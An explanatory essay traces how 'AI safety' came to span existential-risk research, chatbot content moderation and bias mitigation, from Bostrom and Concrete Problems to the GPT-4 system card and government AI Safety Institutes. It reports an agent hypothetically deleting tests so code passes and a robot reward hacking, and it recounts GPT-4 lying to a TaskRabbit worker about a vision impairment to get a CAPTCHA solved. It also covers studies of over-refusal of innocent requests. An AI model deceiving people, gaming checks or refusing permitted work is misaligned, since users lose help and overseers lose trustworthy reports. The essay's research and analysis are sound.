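# How "AI safety" came to mean both chatbot content moderation and catastrophic-risk research

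## The three kinds of work called "AI safety"

"AI safety" names a research field, teams inside technology companies and a recurring subject of legislation, but it has no single agreed meaning. Some people use it for research on preventing AI from causing mass death or escaping human control, such as testing whether an AI program will sabotage an attempt to shut it down. Others use it for the rules that keep a chatbot from writing insults or encouraging self-harm, such as a policy on what it may tell a teenager about dieting. Still others use it for the effort to correct systems that treat some groups of people worse than others, such as measuring whether a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. These kinds of work developed separately, with their own vocabularies, and most of the public encountered them under one name only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

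Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent AI from causing mass death, loss of human control or comparable disasters. Nonprofits, university groups and teams at AI companies do this work. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry about such risks to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion." Organized work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute used the word "friendly" rather than "safe," and its stated mission until 2006 was to create a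 "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," according to the wiki *Timeline of AI safety*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, supplied the best-known version of the argument. Suppose someone gives a machine far more intelligent than any human the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory would serve that goal, and so would stopping anyone who tried to switch the machine off. The machine needs no malice to do these things, because staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom added that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically have kinder aims. His book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide audience in 2014. They lead to the technical problem of alignment, which is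 making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an outside study of this community, traces the community's foundations to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Content moderation means deciding which text or images a service may show or generate, and enforcing those decisions. The online industry calls the teams that do this, and that deal with abuse and illegal material generally, "trust and safety" teams. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues found the phrase in a 1999 press release from the auction site eBay advertising escrow services and customer support. Three years later, eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a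 "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to catch fraudulent sellers before buyers paid them. "Safety" here meant protecting a website's users, mainly from each other.

The list of dangers grew with the internet. Early teams dealt with scams, spam, trolling and malware, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, and social media then expanded the work to everything else people post. By the mid-2010s the largest platforms had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work, as Citron and Waldman report in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. Cryst and colleagues' list of priorities includes child exploitation, suicide, terrorism, hate speech, fraud and misinformation. Such rules always leave gaps. In Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety* (2025), Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, gives the example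 of the comment "nice sweater", which breaks no policy on bullying but may be bullying, depending on who writes it to whom.

Chatbots changed the job of moderation because a chatbot company moderates what its own product writes, rather than what users post. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who previously worked on digital safety at TikTok, argues that social media amplified material that users made, whereas the newest AI systems generate, decide and act.

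Bias mitigation is work to stop a system from treating or depicting groups of people unfairly. Before 2022, the computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who did it more often called it "fairness" or "AI ethics" than safety. Bias often starts in the training data. In Conn (2016), *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described a notorious case in which Google's photo software labeled people of color as gorillas. By his account, the classifier had been trained on pictures of white people and monkeys, but none of people with darker skin. Nobody at Google intended the insult. When a system helps decide who gets a job, medical care or bail, the same kind of error can wrongly deny people these things, and one program can repeat it across thousands of decisions.

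### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request, usually because its developers trained it to do so. A language model that has completed only its first round of training has not learned to refuse. GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes giving it a list of English fruit names with their French translations that ends at "Apple"; the model would be expected to add "Pomme." If such a model is given the opening of an insulting joke, it will tend to complete it. Developers add refusals afterward, normally by combining human ratings, written rules and filters.

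To train a chatbot on human ratings, developers have the model write two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. They use thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much people will like a given answer. They then adjust the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. In a 2017 paper, OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method for systems simpler than chatbots; 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists Amodei and Paul Christiano among the paper's six authors. If the raters consistently preferred "I can't help with that" to a working recipe for poison, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse, even for poisons that no rater ever saw. Because this is a tendency rather than a fixed rule, a user who asks for the recipe as part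 of a short story may still get it, and a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process may get a refusal.

Companies write rules so that raters know which answers to prefer. A second model can grade the chatbot's answers against these rules, and its grades replace some of the human ratings. Developers can also apply rules without raters by putting instructions before every conversation, where users ordinarily do not see them.

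A filter is a separate program that reads the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks whatever it classifies as forbidden. This part comes most directly from the platforms. David Sullivan, who directs an industry body for trust and safety, told Frazier and colleagues that the field had used automation from the start, first against spam and later in the form of machine-learning classifiers. Because the filter is separate from the chatbot, it can catch an answer that training failed to prevent.

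None of these methods depends on the topic. A company can use them to make its chatbot refuse to write a slur or to explain a nerve agent, and the user may see nearly the same apology in both cases.

### Four cases

The kinds of work are easier to tell apart through examples than through definitions. The table below gives four examples: a chatbot declines to tell an ethnic joke, an image generator alters users' requests so that its pictures show a wider range of people, a chatbot refuses to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) acts against its instructions when nobody is watching.

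| Case | Who causes the harm? | How severe is it? | Would a refusal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic joke | The user who wants it, with the company's product as writer | Insult, and some contribution to prejudice | Yes for this copy, though the user can find another joke in seconds |
| Altered image requests | The developer, through skewed data or a clumsy correction | Unfair or false pictures, repeated in great numbers | No, because the user asked for nothing objectionable |
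| Pathogen | A malicious user, with the model as helper | Possibly mass death | Yes, if the user lacked exactly the help that the model withholds |
| Unsupervised agent | The system, through a fault that nobody intended | Anything from a deleted file to loss of human control | No, because nobody made a harmful request |

The rule against the joke is ordinary content moderation, with some bias mitigation, since it exists to protect ethnic groups. People disagree more about whether there is a harm to prevent here than in the other cases. Sullivan observed that people tend to see platform moderation as censorship when it removes what they like and as essential when it removes what they don't, and the same applies here.

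The image generator does not refuse the request. When a user types "a doctor," a generator trained on unrepresentative pictures returns mostly white men, so the company has software add a few words about ethnicity or sex before the request reaches the generator. The user gets a slightly different picture from the one the typed words would have produced. If the request was for a historical scene in which everyone was the same ethnicity or sex, the added words make the picture inaccurate.

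The pathogen case belongs to two kinds of work at once. It is content moderation because a company decides that its service may not generate certain text and enforces the decision with ratings, rules and filters. It also falls under catastrophic risk because of the harm that could result, and Vykhrest lists help with weapons development under that heading. The two overlap because content moderation is defined by the activity and catastrophic risk by the outcome. Someone who wants chatbots to stop refusing requests, without exception, is therefore also asking for this refusal to go. How much protection the refusal gives depends on what the user already knows and on whether the user could get the rest from another model or a library.

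Content moderation cannot prevent some of the ways an AI agent can fail. Suppose a company tells an agent to make a failing piece of software pass its tests without touching the tests, and overnight the agent deletes them. The request was innocent, so the agent had no reason to decline it, and a filter for forbidden words would find none in a file deletion. Training the system to have different aims, monitoring its actions, or limiting what it can reach might help. Making it more willing to refuse instructions could make matters worse, because it might also refuse an instruction to stop.

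### Why the existential-risk community took up the name

The agent is also the case nearest to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind, though "safety" is a mild word for their community's concerns. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits its own computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in 2011, when he was writing about superintelligence, including proposals to keep such a system sealed inside its hardware. The wider community adopted the label later, around 2015 according to Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who has long worked on existential risk. He regards the adoption as an effort to make the subject respectable by broadening it to include such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

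Academics long dismissed researchers on existential risk as "very fringe," Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the suspicion they faced to what you feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

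Krueger's example of the broadened subject is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from a badly designed system. It uses an office cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have set the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over the vase in its path (a negative side effect), and one that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own cameras (reward hacking). In other cases, the objective is right but impractical to check each time. The robot cannot ask whether someone still wants every object it finds, so it has to learn to throw out candy wrappers and keep cellphones, a problem the paper calls scalable oversight. The learning itself can also cause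 harm, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or brings to an office the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The agenda was so broad because these descriptions don't specify how severe an accident must be. Under distributional shift alone, Amodei and colleagues mentioned both a language model that outputs offensive text and an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid. They wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. But in the interview Conn published, Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that some of Bostrom's scenarios arise from the same problems in a system more powerful than humans.

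The paper covered a narrower range of subjects than its reputation suggests. Amodei and colleagues put fairness, privacy, security and the deliberate abuse of AI into a short list near the end, headed "Related Problems in Safety." Their definition of an accident covers the overnight agent but not the would-be poisoner's request. The list does not include content moderation as platforms understand it. Even so, the heading already treats discrimination and misuse as safety problems of some sort, which left room for the meaning of "safety" to broaden.

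The evidence from 2016 is mixed on whether the authors chose this breadth to win respectability. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and proposed to ground it in real machine learning. Amodei gave Baum an engineer's reasons. He had seen speech recognizers that did well on clean recordings fail on accented speech, he had the Google photo case in mind, and he wanted problems he could test repeatedly. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking and called his difference with them "more tactical," but he did not mention making their ideas presentable. Some of the authors did have ties to people with those ideas. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, noted that four of the authors were friends and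 technical advisors of his organization, and recommended the paper to anyone interested in reducing risks from advanced AI.

Krueger has good support for his claim about the paper's effect, as opposed to its motive. Amodei was surprised at how warmly people received the paper. Oren Etzioni, a prominent skeptic of long-term AI risk, called its authors "the right people asking the right questions." In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of these years, Krueger credits the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference with bringing the subject some legitimacy. The drawback, he writes later in the memoir, was that mainstream AI received a "sanitized, 'x-risk-free' version."

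Ben Landau-Taylor gives a rival account in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, in which outsiders broadened the term. He writes that people worried about extinction first called themselves advocates of AI safety, and that factions with smaller concerns then co-opted the name. That may well describe later years, but Krueger's version fits 2016 better, since the people who put vases and offensive text under the heading of AI safety included advisors to a funder of existential-risk work. Both senses were already in use by then. In the interview with Baum, Amodei said he disagreed with "the AI safety community," by which he meant the people who worried about Bostrom's scenarios. Two months earlier he had published a paper with "AI safety" in its title and a cleaning robot as its main example.

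## How the meanings merged between 2022 and 2024

### Image generators and the first combined lists

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to DALL·E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company had to decide what users could make with it, and it called nearly all of these decisions safety. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), early users had made over 3 million images by mid-May, and the company had enhanced its "safety system" by improving its text filters and its automatic detection of people who broke the content rules.

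OpenAI's main page for *DALL·E 2* has a section headed "A focus on safety." It lists limits on violent, hateful and adult images, a block on photorealistic faces of real people, a ban on political images and a gradual release to more users. A social network moderator would have recognized all of these measures except perhaps the gradual release. The credits put safety staff in a single group with communications, policy, legal, operations and security.

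Bias joined the list in July, when OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to return a more varied set of people if a user asked for a picture of a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter." In OpenAI's own test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The title of the announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, lists bias and safety as separate aims. But the text treats the bias technique as a safety measure too, because it goes on to describe "other steps" OpenAI had taken "to improve our safety systems," such as rejecting uploaded photos of realistic faces.

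OpenAI's engineers also had a technical reason to treat moderation and bias together. Before training DALL·E 2, they filtered unwanted images out of its data so that the model would not learn to make them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this filtering "created or amplified" the model's biases toward certain demographic groups. A filter that removes more pictures of one group than of another changes how often each group appears in the results. Moderation had caused a fairness problem, and the engineers had to adjust the training to undo it.

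### The warning on LessWrong

Some people in the existential-risk community disliked this use of their word before ChatGPT came out. Yitz (2022) complained about it on September 23, 2022, in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of that community discusses its work. The post begins with a user who types an innocent request into a new AI product, gets a notice about "potentially sensitive content," and is supposed to feel protected. Yitz suspected that companies were mostly protecting themselves from liability.

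Yitz also argued in the post that a model that can produce a harmful result is not aligned, even if a filter keeps users from seeing the result, and that serious faults might go unnoticed because the filter hides them from everyone outside the company. Yitz expected people who saw companies present censorship as AI safety to dismiss the whole field, including research on extinction risk, and some of them to start working against it. Yitz worried most about losing open-source programmers, who might otherwise have helped.

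Yitz partly blamed the community itself. Many people regarded OpenAI as the representative of the older, existential kind of AI safety, yet its best-known safety measures were releasing GPT-2 in stages and forbidding users to make or edit photorealistic faces with DALL·E. Whether or not these measures were good, somebody had chosen to market them as safety and risk reduction.

The post's evidence is thin. Yitz picked five tweets "more-or-less randomly" from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics." One commenter pointed out that none of them had reached 1,000 likes, and another said that for every such tweet he could find two that argued the opposite. Daniel Paleka asked who, among people whose opinions would ever matter, understood both kinds of work, liked one, disliked the other and still confused them. The post doesn't show how common the confusion was in 2022, but it does show that some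 people were already mocking "AI safety" as censorship two months before ChatGPT, and that at least one person with a background in public relations thought this was a problem.

The top-rated comment came from a user called Raemon, who had recently learned that companies like YouTube used "safety" as a term of art for "things that are more like pornography and racism." He thought the two definitions had "accidentally bumped into each other," but added that some people entering the field were blurring the distinction themselves. Some were confused or had never heard the arguments about existential risk, he wrote, and others had heard them but "rounded them" to a nearer problem that seemed more tractable, more interesting or more politically convenient.

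Another commenter, Paul Tiplady, thought the companies were responding rationally to bad publicity. In 2016 trolls had coaxed Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist tweets, newspapers had since run many articles about biased AI, and a company like Google could expect similar coverage if its models wrote anything offensive. A user called cata described a conversation with a manager on OpenAI's safety team, who had argued that learning to stop models from producing certain outputs might teach researchers something about alignment. But cata had not taken a job there and could not say whether the argument was right or just sounded nice.

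### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 system card

ChatGPT brought this vocabulary to far more people. In the November announcement, OpenAI (2022) said the model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and "reject inappropriate requests." The company wrote that it used a filter to warn about or block some kinds of "unsafe content," so "unsafe" now described text. Its main example of a "safety mitigation" was a large reduction in harmful and untruthful answers, which it achieved by training on human ratings. Nothing in the announcement concerned mass death or loss of human control.

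All three traditions nevertheless contributed to the product. The training on human ratings came from Christiano and Amodei's line of research, and the filter was a platform tool. OpenAI also ran a contest for users who reported problems with the model, with a prize of up to $500 in credits. The idea came partly from a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The report was about paying people to find algorithmic harms, as software companies pay people to find security holes.

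OpenAI put the different meanings side by side in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them, lists twelve subjects under "safety challenges." Some are in the table below. The others are false statements that the model presents as fact, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, interactions with other systems, economic effects, faster AI development, and users' overreliance on the model. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to help with the testing, from fields including fairness research, alignment research and "industry trust and safety."

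| Subject | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or violent text | Asked for it, directly and with tricks | An early version suggested ways to word antisemitism so that Twitter would not remove it |
| Bias | Looked for stereotypes and unequal treatment | Some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote |
| Weapons | Compared the model with search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | It sometimes saved hours of research, but many answers were too vague to use or wrong |
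| Power-seeking | Tried to get the model to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | It failed at this |

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, ran the power-seeking test, which was based directly on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's concerns. Its researchers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a system, given a little money and a cloud account, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

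The center didn't have the final version of GPT-4 or permission to train it further for the task, so OpenAI concluded only that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

In a footnote to its list, OpenAI said that the categories overlapped, that bias, misinformation and harmful content were "often deeply intertwined," and that "drawing distinctions between these can narrow the problem." This remark did not cover weapons or power-seeking, which each had their own section. OpenAI did not rank the twelve items by severity, so readers had to work out for themselves which ones could kill large numbers of people.

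To show that its training had made GPT-4 safer, OpenAI reported figures on content moderation. The model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor. The power-seeking test and the work on weapons produced no scores that a company could compare from year to year, so people looking for a measure of "safety" found one of content moderation.

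Refusals had also begun to take the place of bias mitigation. When asked "Who are the people getting married?", the early version of GPT-4 made up couples such as Lisa and Mark. OpenAI presented this as a bias about sexuality, since the couples were always a man and a woman. The released version avoided the bias by declining to answer, saying that it could not provide information about individuals' personal lives. OpenAI acknowledged that refusals can help against leading questions that invite a stereotype, but can also make bias worse, for example if a model refuses to insult one group and agrees to insult another.

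Three weeks later OpenAI published a shorter statement for the public, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). Its headings include protecting children, respecting privacy and improving factual accuracy. The 82% figure appears again in the passage on children, right after a ban on hateful, harassing, violent and adult content. The statement discusses alignment in a few sentences near the end, where it calls for more research and for governance that keeps developers from cutting corners. It does not mention bias, weapons or extinction by name. A newcomer who read only this page would have thought AI safety was mainly consumer protection.

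### Two governments define the term

Governments then wrote the broad meaning into official documents. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and both Britain and the United States announced AI Safety Institutes that week. The British institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary quoted I. J. Good as saying that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" came at the start of the existential-risk tradition.

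At its end, the same paper defines AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI," which is much broader than Good's concern. The harms may be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. This seems to cover almost any objection to AI. The government used "AI security" more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems from attackers.

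The UK's AI Safety Institute planned to start with four kinds of tests. One would check whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or obtain weapons. Another would cover loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive human operators or to replicate. A third would look at how easily people could break a model's safeguards. The fourth, on "societal impacts," would cover privacy, biased outputs, psychological effects and damage to democracy. In its launch statement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore "all the risks," from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it described as the most unlikely but extreme case.

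A week later, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, what "safety" had meant there (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford first said it meant "really two things": who gets access to powerful capabilities, and whether a system's actions match its user's intentions. He then added that the summit had also discussed bias and discrimination. Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford answered, explaining that the summit had considered anything that put the public at risk or threatened social harm. This broader account covered nearly everything in the government's written definition.

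Clifford told the committee that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that he expected "fierce international debate" over how far to treat bias and unequal economic effects as safety issues. Later he described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed to be working class. He said that whether this was a safety question was "semantics," but that most people in the room had felt somebody needed to fix it.

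The US government was more deliberate. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. An official's background note, circulated by the White House press pool (2023), listed "Defining AI Safety" under the first of three goals. Harris wanted other countries to address the "full spectrum" of risk, from possible catastrophes to bias, discrimination and misinformation that were already doing damage. She also used the other side's strongest word, "existential", for present harms. The National (2023) reported her argument that losing access to health care, or going to prison because of faulty facial recognition, would "feel existential" to the person concerned. Philosophers mean something different by "existential risk", and her argument relies on listeners knowing both meanings.

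The American institute's remit matched the speech. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, the institute would develop standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and methods to reduce algorithmic discrimination and protect privacy. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) described a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to workforce skills. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency in charge, was also recruiting companies and researchers for a consortium to improve AI's "safety and trustworthiness" (NIST, 2023), a phrase that included concerns "safety" alone might have left out.

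### Google's reorganization, Gemini and the advisory panel

At Google the meanings merged through a reorganization, which did not require anyone to take a position on what "safety" meant. By early 2024 the company had moved 90% of its AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety department, according to a spokesman whom Albergotti cites from Wired. People who had worked on ethics now worked in a department with "safety" in its name.

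In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew attention for its pictures of historical people. When users asked for America's founding fathers, it showed some of them as Black. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 was to vary the people whenever a request did not specify race or gender. That rule would have had the same weakness if the company had applied it literally, because the phrase "founding fathers" does not specify race, even though the founders are known to have been white.

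The mistake was a failure of bias mitigation and endangered nobody. People argued about it as an AI safety issue because companies had spent nearly two years presenting bias mitigation as part of safety, and because critics on the right, who had their own reasons to object, adopted the term. Albergotti reported that some advocates worried the episode would hurt the whole AI safety movement.

On March 5 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of executives, academics and others who advised the White House, held a panel discussion on what the term should include. Most of what is publicly known about the discussion comes from one attendee, whom Albergotti quotes anonymously. The attendee had the impression that the industry increasingly wanted "AI safety" to cover more than physical threats. The attendee also described a worry that, because content moderation is inherently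 political and preventing bioweapons is not, using one term for both might lead conservatives to hear "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI."

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed that anyone had expanded the term. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and then companies' trust and safety teams had done the foundational work on safe algorithms, always with a broad definition. The British, she said, had tried to narrow that definition to technical problems of future advanced systems. In her view, Harris's speech had kept to the older, broader usage.

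Nelson describes the work accurately, but the name she gives it is doubtful. The researchers she had in mind mostly called their subject "fairness" or "ethics," and Albergotti reports that until recently, people who worked on algorithmic bias considered their field entirely separate from AI safety. Nelson is also only partly right about Britain. The British institute did concentrate on the most advanced systems, so it had little to do with ordinary software such as a program for sorting job applications, but it defined harm as broadly as Harris did in her speech.

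### Collision, capture or a search for allies

People who regret the merger disagree about who caused it. Raemon's explanation, that the two meanings collided by accident, fits the events of 2022 well. When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to outside users, it needed content moderation, as eBay and the social networks had before it, and that work was already commonly called "trust and safety." OpenAI also employed people who used "safety" to mean alignment, so both uses could appear on one web page without anyone planning it. The ChatGPT announcement also fits this explanation, as does Google's reorganization, in which the existential-risk community seems to have had no part.

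The merging of the meanings was much less accidental from March 2023 onward. OpenAI's staff considered in writing whether to distinguish some of the harms on their list more sharply, and gave a reason not to. British officials wrote a formal definition of the term, and defining it was a stated goal of Harris's trip to London. These people knew that the term had more than one possible meaning and chose the broad one.

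Yudkowsky suspected that people in the field of AI bias had captured the term. He told Albergotti that most of them had been "very scornful" of extinction risk, and guessed that this faction wanted to broaden every word for anti-extinction work "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts." There is much better evidence that people who cared about bias wanted the broad meaning in official use than that they wanted to kill anti-extinction efforts. Nelson argued in the journal *Science* in July 2023 that safe AI also meant protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, and the Biden administration adopted much the same position that November. So capture, in the mild sense of a successful campaign to broaden the term, explains a good part of the American institute's remit.

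Yudkowsky was guessing about the hostile motive, and nothing in the speeches or official papers points to such a plan. Harris kept catastrophic risks in her "full spectrum," and the American institute kept nuclear weapons in its mandate. Yudkowsky could reply that adding subjects is how one would dilute a field, and the remits alone don't rule that out. But the dates also fit his guess poorly. OpenAI had put moderation and bias under "safety" by July 2022, a year before Nelson's article, and at Google it was the ethics team that was absorbed into another department.

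Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, made a related charge that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to stop research on extinction risk. He called the confusion "purposeful" and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff," meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Even if they did benefit for a while, that wouldn't show they had caused the confusion, and it wasn't obvious that they still benefited after Gemini.

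The third explanation is that existential-risk advocates stretched the term to gain respectability or allies. This has good support for the years around 2015, when their community adopted a mild, general name for its subject. That choice made the later merger easier. The field had already described offensive text as a kind of accident, so it could not easily object when a company called its insult filter a safety system.

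The case is weaker for 2022 to 2024. Some members of the community have accused colleagues at OpenAI of blurring the two senses to win influence inside the company, but these are recollections and suspicions that no documents support. The conversation that cata reported suggests a more innocent explanation. Researchers cannot run an experiment on a machine takeover, so they look for a smaller failure that they can easily measure today, such as a model breaking a rule against certain text. A researcher could sincerely believe that this was alignment research while the product team used the results to block erotica.

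The British institute is the best evidence for the third explanation. Its founders worried mainly about the most powerful systems and drew heavily on the existential-risk tradition, but they still included bias and economic harm in their definition. The hearing suggests two reasons. Some civil society groups had complained that the summit excluded them and their concerns, and Clifford made a point of telling the committee that one opening presentation had dealt with bias. He also wanted a declaration that all 28 countries present, including China, could sign, and he said the text had to stay "relatively high-level" for that reason. A broad meaning of "safety" helped with both problems. The founders were looking for allies, but they were government officials with a summit to run, and not necessarily advocates for work on extinction.

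None of the three explanations gives enough weight to the companies' commercial interests, which Yitz and Tiplady had pointed to in 2022. A firm that fears lawsuits and hostile headlines has a reason to restrict what its product writes, and "safety" is a more attractive name for the restriction than "liability." This explains why OpenAI's public statements gave so much more room to forbidden content than to loss of control, which collision, capture and the search for allies do not. OpenAI came close to admitting the point in another footnote to the GPT-4 system card. It wrote that "unwanted" content is sometimes content the user did not ask for and sometimes content the provider does not want to share, and that justifying the second kind of filtering "is less straightforward."

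## The case for separate names

People who want to split "AI safety" up again argue that using one name for such different kinds of work leads to mistakes, however the term came to cover them. Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher in quantum computing, was new to the field when he took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that November in which Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other."

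### Different problems and precise words

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted one name for keeping AIs from killing everyone and another for making banks' AIs lend fairly. He said that broadening definitions is usually foolish because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems ..."

His lending example is a good one. A bank that suspects its software of discriminating can compare the approval rates of applicants with similar incomes and debts, correct the software, and compare again a few months later. The errors hurt people, but they leave records, and the bank can reverse many of them. Nobody can correct the software after an AI takeover, so researchers on extinction risk can't use a method that needs a second attempt.

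This shows that the problems need different thinking, but not that a shared name does harm. "Medicine" covers both skin grafts and epidemics, and hardly anyone confuses a dermatologist with an epidemiologist, because each specialty also has its own name. In 2024, by contrast, only some of the work called AI safety had another familiar name. People who worked on bias could still call it fairness or ethics, but those who worked on extinction risk had mostly used "AI safety," so they lost more when the term broadened.

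Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, would use the umbrella term less. He told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings) should talk about deepfakes, and those worried about the risks of open-source models should talk about those risks. He guessed that the use of "safety" was near its peak and that other adjectives would soon replace it.

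Research on how to measure safety has since given Aguirre some support. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 192 models on eight widely used safety tests to see whether models that did well on one tended to do well on the rest, as they would if safety were a single quality. A single underlying trait explained 47% of the differences between models, while three traits explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests had almost no relation to how truthful it was. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more innocent ones that looked harmful, so the same change can raise a model's score on one safety test and lower it on another.

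*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) makes a similar complaint about HELM Safety, a collection of tests that reports one overall score. Four of its parts might measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but three no longer distinguish between models, and the fourth combines distinct kinds of harm in one number. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety.

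But precise words can become vague too. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns that people use "misalignment" for both accidental factual errors and strategic attempts to get around oversight. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger describes a researcher who told him "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff," and remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Aguirre's advice seems to work best for particular harms. The meaning of "deepfake" is hard to stretch because the word refers to a kind of object, while the meaning of a research field's name changes with what its researchers choose to work on.

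### One agency for every harm

Albergotti himself argued that no agency or profession could do everything that some people were suggesting for AI safety. He compared it to expanding the job of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects Americans from physical harm at work. Under the expanded job, OSHA would also have to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, make sure that companies' products were safe and cut carbon emissions. He thought the people guarding against nuclear war and bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of generated pictures.

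Unlike Yudkowsky, he regarded current AI as a set of automation tools and true intelligence as something that might come one day. So a person can want separate names without expecting a machine takeover.

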